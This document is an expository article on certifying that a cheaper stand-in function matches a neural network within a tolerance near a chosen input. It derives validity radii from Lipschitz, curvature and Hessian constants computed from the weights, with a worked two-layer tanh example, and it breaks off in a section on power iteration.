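# Certified approximation of neural network outputs: deriving validity radii from model weights

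## What a certified approximation promises

Certified approximation of a neural network means replacing the network near one chosen input with a function that is faster to compute, and proving how far the two outputs can differ there. A neural network transforms numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, usually adds a vector of constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each resulting number. Common activations are tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, so anyone who has them can calculate a limit on how quickly the output changes as the input moves. They can use that limit to prove, without test data, that the faster function is safe to use within a certain distance of the chosen input.

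Certified approximations are needed when one computation replaces another. Engineers shrink networks to fit small devices by storing the weights in fewer bits or deleting some of them, and *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the shrunken network still behaves like the original. Encrypted inference runs a network on data that the server cannot read. The standard encryption scheme can only add, multiply and rotate arrays, so a polynomial has to replace each activation function, and *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the resulting output error. In control engineering, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) trains a network to imitate a controller that solves an optimization problem at every time step. *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes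 a cache of functions that take less computation than the model and reproduce its answers near past queries. Each function has a radius computed from the model's weights, and the full model runs only when no stored function covers the new query.

### The certificate

Write f for the original network, g for the stand-in and x0 for the centre, the input around which g imitates f. A certificate consists of a tolerance δ, a validity radius r, and a proof of this statement:

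for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ r, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the length of a vector. The norm on the left measures how far the input is from the centre, and the one on the right measures how far apart the two outputs are at the same input. "For every" includes inputs that nobody has tried, that would never occur naturally, and that an adversary picked to make g fail.

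The certificate covers the centre x0, so the fitting error ‖f(x0) − g(x0)‖ must be at most δ. If a stand-in has an error of 0.2 at the centre, it has no certificate with δ = 0.1 at any radius. A valid certificate stays valid when r shrinks or δ grows. In practice δ usually comes from the application, and r is the number to find.

The guarantee covers only the approximation's agreement with f. If f misreads a road sign at x0, a certified approximation reproduces that wrong output to within δ.

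The same inequality goes by several names. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call two networks ε-equivalent when their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in a set X. Li and colleagues call the property ε-similarity. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces a whole network with a piecewise affine function and requires the maximum error to be at most a fixed δ. These works allow X to be a whole input domain. When g approximates the network well only near x0, the natural choice of X is a ball around x0.

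### Why the norm belongs in the statement

Three norms are in common use. For the vector (3, 4), the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 7, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4. The set of inputs "within r of x0" is a round ball under ℓ2 and a box under ℓ∞, where each coordinate can change by up to r independently.

Changing all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 greyscale image by 0.01 moves the image by 0.01 in ℓ∞ but by 0.28 in ℓ2, because √784 = 28. A certificate with ℓ∞ radius 0.01 covers this change, but one with ℓ2 radius 0.1 does not. Changing a single pixel by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 in both norms, so only the ℓ2 certificate covers it. Neither certificate is stronger than the other, and "r = 0.1" does not specify which inputs are safe unless the norm is also given.

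Converting between norms is always possible but often weakens the guarantee. In n dimensions ‖z‖∞ ≤ ‖z‖2 ≤ √n ‖z‖∞, a special case of an inequality that Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, state for all such pairs of norms. An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore contains an ℓ∞ box of radius only r/√n. When Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, reuse constants computed for ℓ2 balls on boxes, the allowance for the output's growth in their simplest bound becomes √n times larger. They also let each coordinate have its own scale, which matters when the inputs have different units, since an unweighted norm gives a change of one degree the same weight as a change of one pascal.

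The choice of output norm also matters when f has many outputs. If a language model scores 10,000 possible next tokens, an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.1 keeps every approximated score within 0.1 of its exact value but allows an ℓ2 error of up to 10.

Text has no obvious ℓp distance. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point to the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. A radius of 2 then means two edits, which has no fixed relation to a radius of 2 in the vectors that a language model computes from the text.

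### Slopes, curvature and their bounds

If an approximation equals f at the centre, its error can grow only as fast as the two functions change. Six quantities describe that change. Some examples use the function h(x1, x2) = x1² + 3x2.

- The gradient ∇f of a function with one output is the vector of its slopes in each input. The gradient of h at (1, 0) is (2, 3).
- The Jacobian extends this to several outputs, with one gradient per row. The map from (x1, x2) to (x1 + 2x2, x1x2) has the Jacobian [[1, 2], [3, 1]] at the point (1, 3).
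- The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The Hessian of h is [[2, 0], [0, 0]] everywhere.
- The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in Euclidean length, and equals its largest singular value. For [[3, 0], [0, 1]] it is 3, reached along the first axis.
- A Lipschitz constant L is a number with ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For tanh, L = 1 works, so moving the input by 0.2 moves the output by at most 0.2.
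- A curvature constant β is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖. For h, β = 2, because the only part of the gradient that varies is 2x1.

For a differentiable function with one output, the smallest valid L on a convex region is the largest gradient length in that region, as Luo and colleagues note for the Euclidean case. For other norms, the gradient must be measured in the dual norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The function 3x1 + 4x2 has gradient (3, 4) everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 5 when input changes are measured in ℓ2 and 7 when they are measured in ℓ∞. Similarly, the smallest valid β for the Euclidean norm is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian in the region.

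A Lipschitz constant may be global, holding for all inputs, or local, holding only inside a stated region. The function h has no global constant, since its slope 2x1 grows without limit. It has the local constant √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.61 on the strip where x1 lies between −1 and 1. A radius computed from a local constant is valid only if the ball fits inside the region where the constant holds.

Which constants exist depends on the activation function. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and Sharifi and Fazlyab give 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 as the maximum absolute value of its second derivative, so a tanh network has both a Lipschitz constant L and a curvature constant β. A ReLU network also has a Lipschitz constant, but in general it has no curvature constant because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

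### Labels and averages

Adversarial robustness is a better-known guarantee with a similar form. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines a classifier as robust around a given input c if every x within ε of c has the same top class as c. Robustness therefore compares f with itself at two inputs and requires only the label to match. Luo and colleagues prove that the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of m/(√2 L), where m is the gap between the top score and the runner-up.

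Suppose the scores at c are (5, 1) and L = 1. The gap is 4, so the label cannot change within a distance of 2.83 from c. At a distance of 2.8, the scores may have changed to (3.02, 2.98). A cache that still returned (5, 1) there would have the right label but an error of almost 2 in each score.

A label guarantee can also compare two networks. Teuber and colleagues call networks Top-1 equivalent when they pick the same class at every input in X. Neither this property nor a small output error implies the other. Two networks that output (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) at some input pick the same class, although each score differs by 0.48. With outputs of (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501), they pick different classes even though each score differs by only 0.002. If a certificate bounds the ℓ∞ error by δ, the original network picks the same class as the stand-in wherever the stand-in's top score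 leads by more than 2δ, because an error of δ in each of two scores cannot close a larger gap.

An average error measured on test data is weaker evidence. If a stand-in is off by 0.01 on 9,999 test inputs and by 5 on one, its average error is about 0.0105, well below a tolerance of 0.1, but its largest error is fifty times that tolerance. Testing also misses errors at inputs outside the test set. Kern and colleagues demonstrate this problem in encrypted inference, where polynomials replace the activations. These polynomials are accurate only inside fixed ranges, which designers traditionally estimate by running sample inputs. An input that pushes a single activation outside its range can ruin the whole output. The team's search algorithm made small changes to ordinary images and corrupted the outputs for around 47% of them on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures.

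Li and colleagues agree that test accuracy is inadequate for safety-critical systems, but they find the worst-case form too strict because a single bad input makes it fail. It therefore does not distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. Their certified radius is the largest r at which a random input from the ball satisfies the tolerance with at least a chosen probability. A probability of 99% may well be enough for random sensor noise, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for the remaining 1%, as Kern and colleagues did.

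In control, a worst-case bound is hard to replace with an average error, which doesn't limit how far the system can deviate. Alsmeier and colleagues treat the gap between the imitating network and the original controller as a disturbance, and design the original controller to stay safe under any disturbance up to a fixed size. Their proof needs the bound to hold at every state in the domain, because errors affect later states. By their formula, if each step can magnify an existing deviation by 1.1 and a control error of 0.1 shifts the next state by up to 0.1, the deviation can reach about 1.6 after ten steps.

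### Sound, tight and vacuous

A certificate is sound if no input within its radius violates the tolerance, and a method is sound if every certificate it issues is sound. A certificate is tighter the closer it comes to the best sound one. Suppose a stand-in's error first exceeds δ at a distance of 0.5 from the centre. A claimed radius of 0.45 is then sound and tight, 0.001 is sound but very loose, and 0.6 is unsound. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a certificate can be arbitrarily loose and still be sound. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) lists validity and tightness as separate requirements on an error bound.

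Published constants for activations include an example of each fault. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid as 1, but the exact value is 1/4. A radius based on 1 is still correct, but smaller than necessary. For GELU, an activation common in language models, the survey gives about 1.13, while Magarshak uses about 1.083. The steepest slope of GELU is 1.129, so 1.083 is not a Lipschitz constant, and a proof that relies on it fails even though the number is only 4% too low.

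Soundness comes first because a user cannot tell when it is missing. The scoring at VNN-COMP, an annual contest for tools that prove properties of networks, reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. The paper also notes that many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network.

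A vacuous certificate is true but uninformative, because r is too small or δ too large to matter. For example, class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so any two classifiers agree to within δ = 1 on every class at every input. A certificate with δ = 1 therefore has an infinite radius but is useless. Less obvious cases are common. Sharifi and Fazlyab observe that methods that bound a network's output without computing it exactly tend to give vacuous results when the network is deep or the input region is large.

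Even a tight error bound can fail to certify useful accuracy if the approximation itself is poor. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (2026), on networks that approximate solutions of physical equations, describes a case where the bound was nearly exact but the networks' true errors were larger than the solution itself, so a better proof would not have helped.

### A small network to work with

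A network with six weights is enough to follow every step by hand:

f(x) = W2 tanh(W1 x), with W1 = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and W2 = [1, −1].

The example network computes f(x1, x2) = tanh(2x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 + 2x2). The centre is x0 = (0, 0), where f = 0, and the tolerance is δ = 0.1. Input distances are Euclidean, and since there is one output, the error is the absolute difference |f(x) − g(x)|. The task is to choose an approximation g that takes little compute to evaluate and prove, from the weights W1 and W2 alone, the largest possible radius within which the error stays at or below 0.1. Because the network has only two inputs, one can also calculate directly the radius at which the error first exceeds 0.1 and measure how far the proven radius falls short of it.

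## Choosing the stand-in and turning a tolerance into a radius

To derive a validity radius, we bound the error at distance ρ from the centre by an increasing function of ρ, set that function equal to δ, and solve for ρ. The function depends on the stand-in. In the table, s = x − x0 and e0 is the fitting error. M is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, meaning that ‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖, with the spectral norm on the left.

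| Stand-in g(x) | Error at distance ρ is at most | Validity radius |
|---|---|---|
| constant: f(x0) | Lρ | δ/L |
| linear: f(x0) + ∇f(x0)·s | βρ²/2 | √(2δ/β) |
| quadratic: the linear one plus ½ sᵀ∇²f(x0)s | Mρ³/6 | (6δ/M)^(1/3) |
| fitted function | e0 + (L_f + L_g)ρ | (δ − e0)/(L_f + L_g) |

The constants must hold throughout the ball.

### A constant

The simplest stand-in stores f(x0) and returns it for every nearby input. By the definition of L, the output moves by at most Lρ, which gives r = δ/L. Only the straight lines from x0 to other points matter, because *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) proves, for functions with any number of outputs, that the output changes between two points by at most the distance between them times the largest Jacobian norm on the segment joining them.

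Even the smallest valid L usually makes this radius too small, because L covers every pair of inputs, while the certificate only involves pairs that include x0. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) defines an anchored Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two points at x0. For tanh, the global constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is below 0.582 because tanh is nearly flat there. With δ = 0.1, the global constant gives a radius of 0.1 around 2 and the anchored constant gives 0.17, while the true radius is 0.69.

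### A linear function

The linear stand-in matches both the value and the slope of f at x0. Its error bound follows from Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder. Move from x0 to x along the line x0 + ts, with t running from 0 to 1. The rate of change of f along this line is ∇f(x0 + ts)·s, so

f(x) − f(x0) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x0 + ts)·s dt.

Subtracting ∇f(x0)·s from both sides leaves the error of the stand-in:

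f(x) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ (∇f(x0 + ts) − ∇f(x0))·s dt.

The points x0 + ts and x0 are t‖s‖ apart, so their gradients differ by at most βt‖s‖. The integrand is therefore at most βt‖s‖², and

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ∫₀¹ βt‖s‖² dt = β‖s‖²/2.

Setting the right side equal to δ gives r = √(2δ/β). The same proof works for a network with several outputs if the Jacobian replaces the gradient. The factor ½ cannot be made smaller, because for f(x) = x², β is 2 and the error of the tangent line is exactly ρ².

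The proof compares gradients only with the gradient at x0, so an anchored β is enough here too.

### A quadratic function

Adding the second derivatives at x0 removes the next term of the error. *Optimal Parameter-Free Second-order Acceleration with Inexact Hessians under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves the bound in two steps. First, the gradient is itself a function with several outputs, and M is its curvature constant. Applying the linear result to it over the step ts gives

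‖∇f(x0 + ts) − ∇f(x0) − t∇²f(x0)s‖ ≤ Mt²‖s‖²/2.

Integrating along the line as before then gives

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ∫₀¹ (Mt²‖s‖²/2)‖s‖ dt = M‖s‖³/6,

and so r = (6δ/M)^(1/3). The function x³, with M = 6, reaches this bound exactly.

The same bound can give a linear stand-in a larger radius. Dropping the quadratic term from g changes its value by at most ½‖∇²f(x0)‖ρ², so the error of the linear function is at most ½‖∇²f(x0)‖ρ² + Mρ³/6. If f has little curvature at x0, this can be far below βρ²/2, because β bounds the curvature across the whole region.

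An alternative to a single constant is an interval for the remainder. Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, take a formula, a centre and a region chosen in advance, and combine known bounds for elementary functions such as exp into a bound for the whole formula. For exp(x²) at x0 = 0.2, on the region from −0.5 to 0.5, they obtain

exp(x²) ∈ 1.0408 + 0.41632(x − 0.2) + [0.81728, 1.5382](x − 0.2)².

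The tangent line is therefore off by at most 1.5382ρ², which gives a radius of 0.255 for δ = 0.1. A quadratic stand-in with the midpoint coefficient, 1.1777, is off by at most 0.3605ρ². Solving for ρ with the same δ gives 0.527, but the region ends 0.3 to the right of the centre, so the certified radius is 0.3.

### When a higher order pays

Higher-order stand-ins have larger certified radii when the tolerance δ is small. The linear error bound is no larger than the constant one when ρ ≤ 2L/β, so the linear stand-in has a larger certified radius than the constant when δ < 2L²/β. The quadratic error bound is no larger than the linear one when ρ ≤ 3β/M, so the quadratic stand-in has a larger certified radius than the linear when δ < 9β³/(2M²).

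Entesari and Fazlyab derive similar conditions for a slightly different problem. They bound the largest value that f itself can reach within a distance ε of x0, in three ways:

- Zeroth order: f(x0) + Lε.
- First order: f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖ε + βε²/2.
- Second order: f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖ε + λε²/2 + Mε³/6, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x0, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative.

The first-order bound is at least as tight as the zeroth-order one when ε ≤ 2(L − ‖∇f(x0)‖)/β. The second-order bound is at least as tight as the first-order one when ε ≤ 3(β − λ)/M. Neither threshold can be negative, because L ≥ ‖∇f(x0)‖ and β ≥ λ. Since all three bounds are valid, we can compute each and keep the smallest.

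These conditions apply directly to a constant stand-in, whose error is the distance that f has moved from f(x0). We also have to bound how far f can fall, by applying the same bounds to −f. If f is steep at x0, with a gradient length close to L, the first threshold is close to zero and knowing the gradient hardly helps a constant stand-in. It greatly helps a linear one, because g reproduces the steep part and only the remainder counts as error. The gradient length and λ therefore drop out of the conditions for stand-ins that match them.

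A higher-order stand-in also loses less of its radius when a constant is overestimated. If the computed L is ten times too large, the radius of the constant stand-in shrinks by a factor of 10. The same error in β shrinks the linear radius by a factor of 3.2, and the same error in M shrinks the quadratic radius by a factor of 2.2. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) relies on this effect. Its second- and third-derivative bounds are loose, but they multiply only higher-order remainders, which vanish quickly as the algorithm divides its search region into smaller pieces.

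Second-order bounds take more computation to evaluate. Entesari and Fazlyab tested their bounds on a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 units that steers a simulated quadrotor. Their algorithm splits the input region until the bounds reach a chosen precision. At a precision of 0.01, adding second-order information cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, it cut the number of pieces from 1.61 million to 435,000, but the running time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds because each piece required a Hessian.

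The time it takes to evaluate g matters even more for a stand-in. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, a linear stand-in has 7,850 numbers. A quadratic one has another 307,720 per output, over three million in all. A network of the same input and output size with three hidden layers of 64 units has only about 59,000 weights, so evaluating the full quadratic would take longer than running the network. Quadratic stand-ins suit networks that have few inputs, such as controllers, or whose Hessians have a structure that makes multiplying by them fast.

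### From balls to boxes

Many applications specify a separate range for each input, which gives a box extending d1, …, dn from its centre along the n axes. Entesari and Fazlyab reuse the Euclidean constants by replacing ε in the remainder terms with √(d1² + … + dn²), the distance from the centre to a corner. The error bounds become L, β/2 and M/6 times the first, second and third powers of that distance, respectively. A certificate for a ball of radius r therefore covers any box whose corners lie in the ball.

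The largest cube that fits inside a ball of radius r has half-width r/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For a radius of 0.246, that half-width is 0.174 with two inputs but only 0.0088 with 784. A box with unequal sides can be more useful if one input varies more than the other. With two inputs, for example, a box with half-widths 0.24 and 0.05 also fits inside the ball.

Computing the constant directly for the box norm can give a larger box than converting a Euclidean radius. In the small tanh network, the exact Euclidean constant is √5, so a constant stand-in has r = 0.0447 at δ = 0.1 and a box of half-width 0.0316. The exact Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ input changes is 3, which gives a half-width of 0.0333. The gain is small with two inputs. For the linear case, Sharifi and Fazlyab give the conversion for every ℓp norm. They multiply β by n^(1 − 2/p) when p is above 2 and by 1 otherwise,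 so β stays the same when going from ℓ2 to ℓ1.

### A fitted function

A stand-in need not be a Taylor polynomial. It may be a smaller network or any other function fitted to samples of f, in which case it usually has a nonzero fitting error e0 at the centre. Inserting f(x0) and g(x0) between f(x) and g(x) and applying the triangle inequality gives

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ + ‖f(x0) − g(x0)‖ + ‖g(x0) − g(x)‖ ≤ L_f ρ + e0 + L_g ρ.

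Hence r = (δ − e0)/(L_f + L_g). A fitting error of half the tolerance halves the radius.

If both functions have curvature constants, comparing their gradients at x0 gives a better bound. Let d0 = ‖∇f(x0) − ∇g(x0)‖. Applying the Taylor argument to the single function f − g shows that its size is at most e0 + d0ρ + (β_f + β_g)ρ²/2, and solving for ρ gives

r = (−d0 + √(d0² + 2(β_f + β_g)(δ − e0))) / (β_f + β_g).

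The function g(x) = 0.01 + 0.9(x1 − x2) is an imperfect fit to the small tanh network. At the centre, its value is off by 0.01 and its gradient by 0.141. With the constants derived from the weights, L_f = 4.243 and β_f = 6.928, the triangle inequality gives a certified radius of 0.016, and the gradient comparison gives 0.142.

A single fitted function can be certified over a larger region by using a set of sample points. If every input lies within η of some sample, and the error at each sample is at most e0, the tolerance δ holds throughout the region if η ≤ (δ − e0)/(L_f + L_g). The radius now limits how far apart the samples can be. Alsmeier and colleagues prove a similar bound for a network that imitates a controller, relating the coverage of the training data to Lipschitz constants. They note that their controller is Lipschitz only within certain irregularly shaped regions. The sample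 nearest to an input may lie in a different region, in which case the Lipschitz constant does not bound the difference between the controller's outputs at the two points.

*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) uses similar bounds for fitted networks as explanatory tools, not as certificates. Lipschitz constants of a trained network's gradient rarely have a closed form, the training error is known only at the samples, and checking the coverage takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions. Covering a square of side 2 with a grid whose cells reach at most 0.0177 from their centres takes 6,400 samples, and covering the corresponding cube in ten dimensions takes about 3 × 10²². Certifying around one centre avoids most of these problems, since one evaluation of f and one of g give e0 exactly.

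### ReLU networks: an exact radius

A ReLU network generally has no curvature constant, so the formula √(2δ/β) does not apply, but a linear stand-in can still be exact. Let z_i be the input to the ReLU of hidden unit i. As long as no z_i changes sign, each ReLU either keeps copying its input or keeps outputting zero, so the network f is a linear function plus a constant and equals its tangent at x0.

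Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate how far this region extends. On it, each z_i is a linear function of the input with gradient ∇z_i, so the Euclidean distance from x0 to the plane where z_i = 0 is |z_i|/‖∇z_i‖. The radius is the minimum over all hidden units:

r = min_i |z_i(x0)| / ‖∇z_i(x0)‖.

The formula also holds for deep layers, even though their gradients change when earlier units switch. As the input moves away from x0, no gradient changes until the first unit switches, so that switch must happen on one of the planes computed at x0. For other input norms, the denominator uses the dual norm.

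For example, if the small network uses ReLU instead of tanh and the centre moves to (1, 0), the hidden values are z1 = 2 and z2 = 1, and both gradients have length √5. The distances to where these values reach zero are 0.894 and 0.447, so f equals x1 − x2 exactly within 0.447 of the centre. At the original centre (0, 0), both hidden values are zero, so the radius is zero.

The radius r does not depend on δ, so a positive tolerance allows extra distance. On any line from x0, the error is still zero when the line leaves the ball, and after that it grows at most L_f + L_g times as fast as the distance. The validity radius for tolerance δ is therefore at least r + δ/(L_f + L_g). In the example, with δ = 0.1, L_f = √5 and L_g = √2, this bound is 0.475, and the true radius is 0.492.

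In practice the linear regions are tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and found a median Euclidean radius of 0.0006 over 10,000 test images, with a maximum of 0.0091. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain that larger networks have smaller regions because they have more units that might switch. They proved that in a randomly initialized network with n units, the average distance to the nearest switch is at least a constant divided by n. In MNIST networks, this distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, so a network with 1,000 hidden units would have a typical radius of about 0.001.

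Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that keeps hidden values away from zero and their gradients small. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same 98% accuracy, and to 0.0297 at 97%. But the penalty changes f, so it helps only someone who can retrain the network.

The calculation needs the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues avoid a separate backward pass for each unit by freezing the switches at x0, which makes the network linear. They run this linear network on the zero input and on one unit vector per input coordinate, then subtract the zero-input result from each of the others. These forward passes can all run in parallel. For colour images with about 270,000 inputs, the method was still too computationally demanding for their hardware, so they measured how much the gradient changed at sampled points, which does not certify anything.

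### The radii for the small network

Consider the tanh network f(x) = tanh(2x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 + 2x2) at the centre (0, 0). Because tanh has slope 1 at zero, the gradient is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1). The constant stand-in is g = 0 and the linear one is g(x) = x1 − x2. The second derivative of tanh is zero at zero, so the Hessian of f vanishes at the centre and the quadratic stand-in is the same as the linear one. The third-order bound therefore certifies the linear stand-in, and evaluating g takes no extra computation.

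Four constants come from the weights. Multiplying the spectral norms of the two layers gives L = 3√2 ≈ 4.243, while the exact global constant is √5 ≈ 2.236. The Hessian formula of Sharifi and Fazlyab gives β = 4√3 ≈ 6.928, and the simpler of two formulas in Entesari and Fazlyab gives M = 18√5 ≈ 40.25. The tolerance is 0.1.

| Stand-in | Information used | Calculation | Certified radius | Share of true radius |
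|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | layer-product L | 0.1/4.243 | 0.024 | 33% |
| g = 0 | exact L | 0.1/2.236 | 0.045 | 63% |
| g = 0 | gradient at x0 and β | √2 ρ + 3.464ρ² = 0.1 | 0.061 | 87% |
| g = 0 | gradient at x0, Hessian at x0 and M | √2 ρ + 6.708ρ³ = 0.1 | 0.069 | 98% |
| g = x1 − x2 | sum of constants | 0.1/(4.243 + 1.414) | 0.018 | 5% |
| g = x1 − x2 | β | √(0.2/6.928) | 0.170 | 46% |
| g = x1 − x2 | Hessian at x0 and M | (0.6/40.25)^(1/3) | 0.246 | 66% |

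The true radius of the constant stand-in is about 0.071. The output grows fastest along the direction (1, −1), where f = 2 tanh(ρ/√2), and this reaches 0.1 at ρ = 0.0708. The exact L still loses a third of that distance, because f approaches the slope √5 only far from the centre, where one tanh is flat and the other is steep. At the centre the two slopes partly cancel. The anchored constant captures this cancellation, and here it takes one line to prove. Since tanh never changes faster than its argument,

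|f(x)| ≤ |(2x1 + x2) − (x1 + 2x2)| = |x1 − x2| ≤ √2‖x‖,

which gives a radius of 0.1/√2 = 0.0707, almost the true one. Such a short proof is rarely available for a deep network.

The conditions of Entesari and Fazlyab predict the order of the rows for g = 0. With the exact L, the first-order bound is tighter up to a distance of 2(2.236 − 1.414)/6.928 = 0.237, and the second-order bound is tighter than the first up to 3 × 6.928/40.25 = 0.516. All the radii for g = 0 are well below both limits.

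The linear stand-in has a true radius of about 0.373. The point (0.372, 0.039), at distance 0.374, already violates the tolerance because f is 0.2325 there and g is 0.333, a difference of 0.1005. The bound using β certifies less than half of this radius, although 4√3 is the exact global curvature constant, because it uses the largest curvature from the start, while the actual Hessian is zero at the centre and grows gradually. The third-order bound takes this gradual growth into account. A numerical search puts the anchored curvature constant at about 1.98, which would give a radius of 0.318, but the search does not prove that constant.

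When the tolerance δ is 1, the bound using β gives a larger radius (0.537) than the third-order bound (0.530), because δ is above the threshold 9β³/(2M²) = 0.92. Below that threshold, the third-order bound gives the larger radius.

A single radius also doesn't show how the error depends on direction. Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer by a matrix, not just a number. For the small network, this certifies an ellipse that extends 0.170 from the centre along (1, 1) but 0.510 along (1, −1). The largest ball inside the ellipse has radius 0.170, so the ellipse is more useful for an application whose inputs vary mostly along (1, −1).

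In the table, summing the Lipschitz constants certifies a radius of only 0.018 for the linear stand-in. This is smaller than the radius certified for the constant one, even though the linear stand-in is valid more than five times as far out. The sum certifies a smaller radius for any g that varies than for a constant, because L_f + L_g is then larger than L_f. It allows for f rising at its maximum rate while g falls at its own, which cannot happen near x0 because both functions have the same gradient there. At (0.05, −0.05), f is 0.09992 and g is 0.1, a difference of 0.00008, but the sum allows a difference of 0.4, almost five thousand times as much.

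Using the triangle inequality to split f and g into separate terms discards the agreement between them. The Taylor proofs preserve it by treating f − g as a single function, whose gradient is zero at the centre and at most βρ at distance ρ. Differential verification applies the same idea when g is itself a network.

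## Computing the constants from the weights alone

The formulas for the validity radius use a Lipschitz constant L, a curvature constant β, or a Lipschitz constant M of the Hessian. The weight matrices and the activation function are enough to bound all three.

### The product of spectral norms

The simplest bound on L is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Luo and colleagues prove it from three facts. The linear part of a layer moves its output by W(x − y), since the bias cancels, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is ‖W‖. Tanh and ReLU have the constant 1. And if two functions f and g have constants L_f and L_g, then

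‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ L_f ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L_f L_g ‖x − y‖.

Applying the last fact once per layer gives L ≤ ‖W1‖ ‖W2‖ ⋯ ‖WN‖. Other activations multiply this bound by their own constants. Four layers of sigmoids multiply it by (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, so using the constant 1 for the sigmoid makes the bound 256 times too large.

The same argument works in other norms. For ℓ∞, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which takes only additions to compute. The small network's weight matrices have ℓ∞ norms of 3 and 2, so the bound is their product, 6, while the true ℓ∞ constant is 3.

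Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If φ has Lipschitz constant L_φ, the block x + φ(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L_φ. Ten such blocks with L_φ = 0.5 give a bound of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. For arbitrary connections, Luo and colleagues multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add the products. For networks that narrow to a single connecting point in places, they also multiply the bounds of the parts between those points. Expanding this product gives the same sum over paths, so the second formula only reduces computation, although they call it significantly tighter. Neither formula covers standard attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant.

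The product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction the next layer stretches most. The small network is far from meeting this condition. W1 stretches (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1, while W2 = [1, −1] stretches (1, −1) by √2 and sends (1, 1) to zero. The product is 3√2 ≈ 4.24.

The gradient of the small network is s1(2, 1) − s2(1, 2), where s1 and s2 are the slopes of the two tanh functions. Its length could reach 3√2 only if the slopes were 1 and −1, which would make the gradient (3, 3), but tanh never has a negative slope. With slopes between 0 and 1, the length is at most √5 ≈ 2.24, which it approaches when one tanh is at its steepest and the other is nearly flat.

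The product is thus 1.9 times too large after two layers. If this factor compounded ten times in a deep network, the bound would be about 600 times too large. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the product as highly conservative and of limited practical use, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the trivial bound. It remains popular because it takes little computation, only one spectral norm per layer.

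### Why power iteration is unsafe on its own

Software usually computes a spectral norm by power iteration. The method starts with any vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The estimate is ‖Wv‖. Since ‖W‖ is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors of length 1, every estimate is at most ‖W‖, and the estimates approach it from below.

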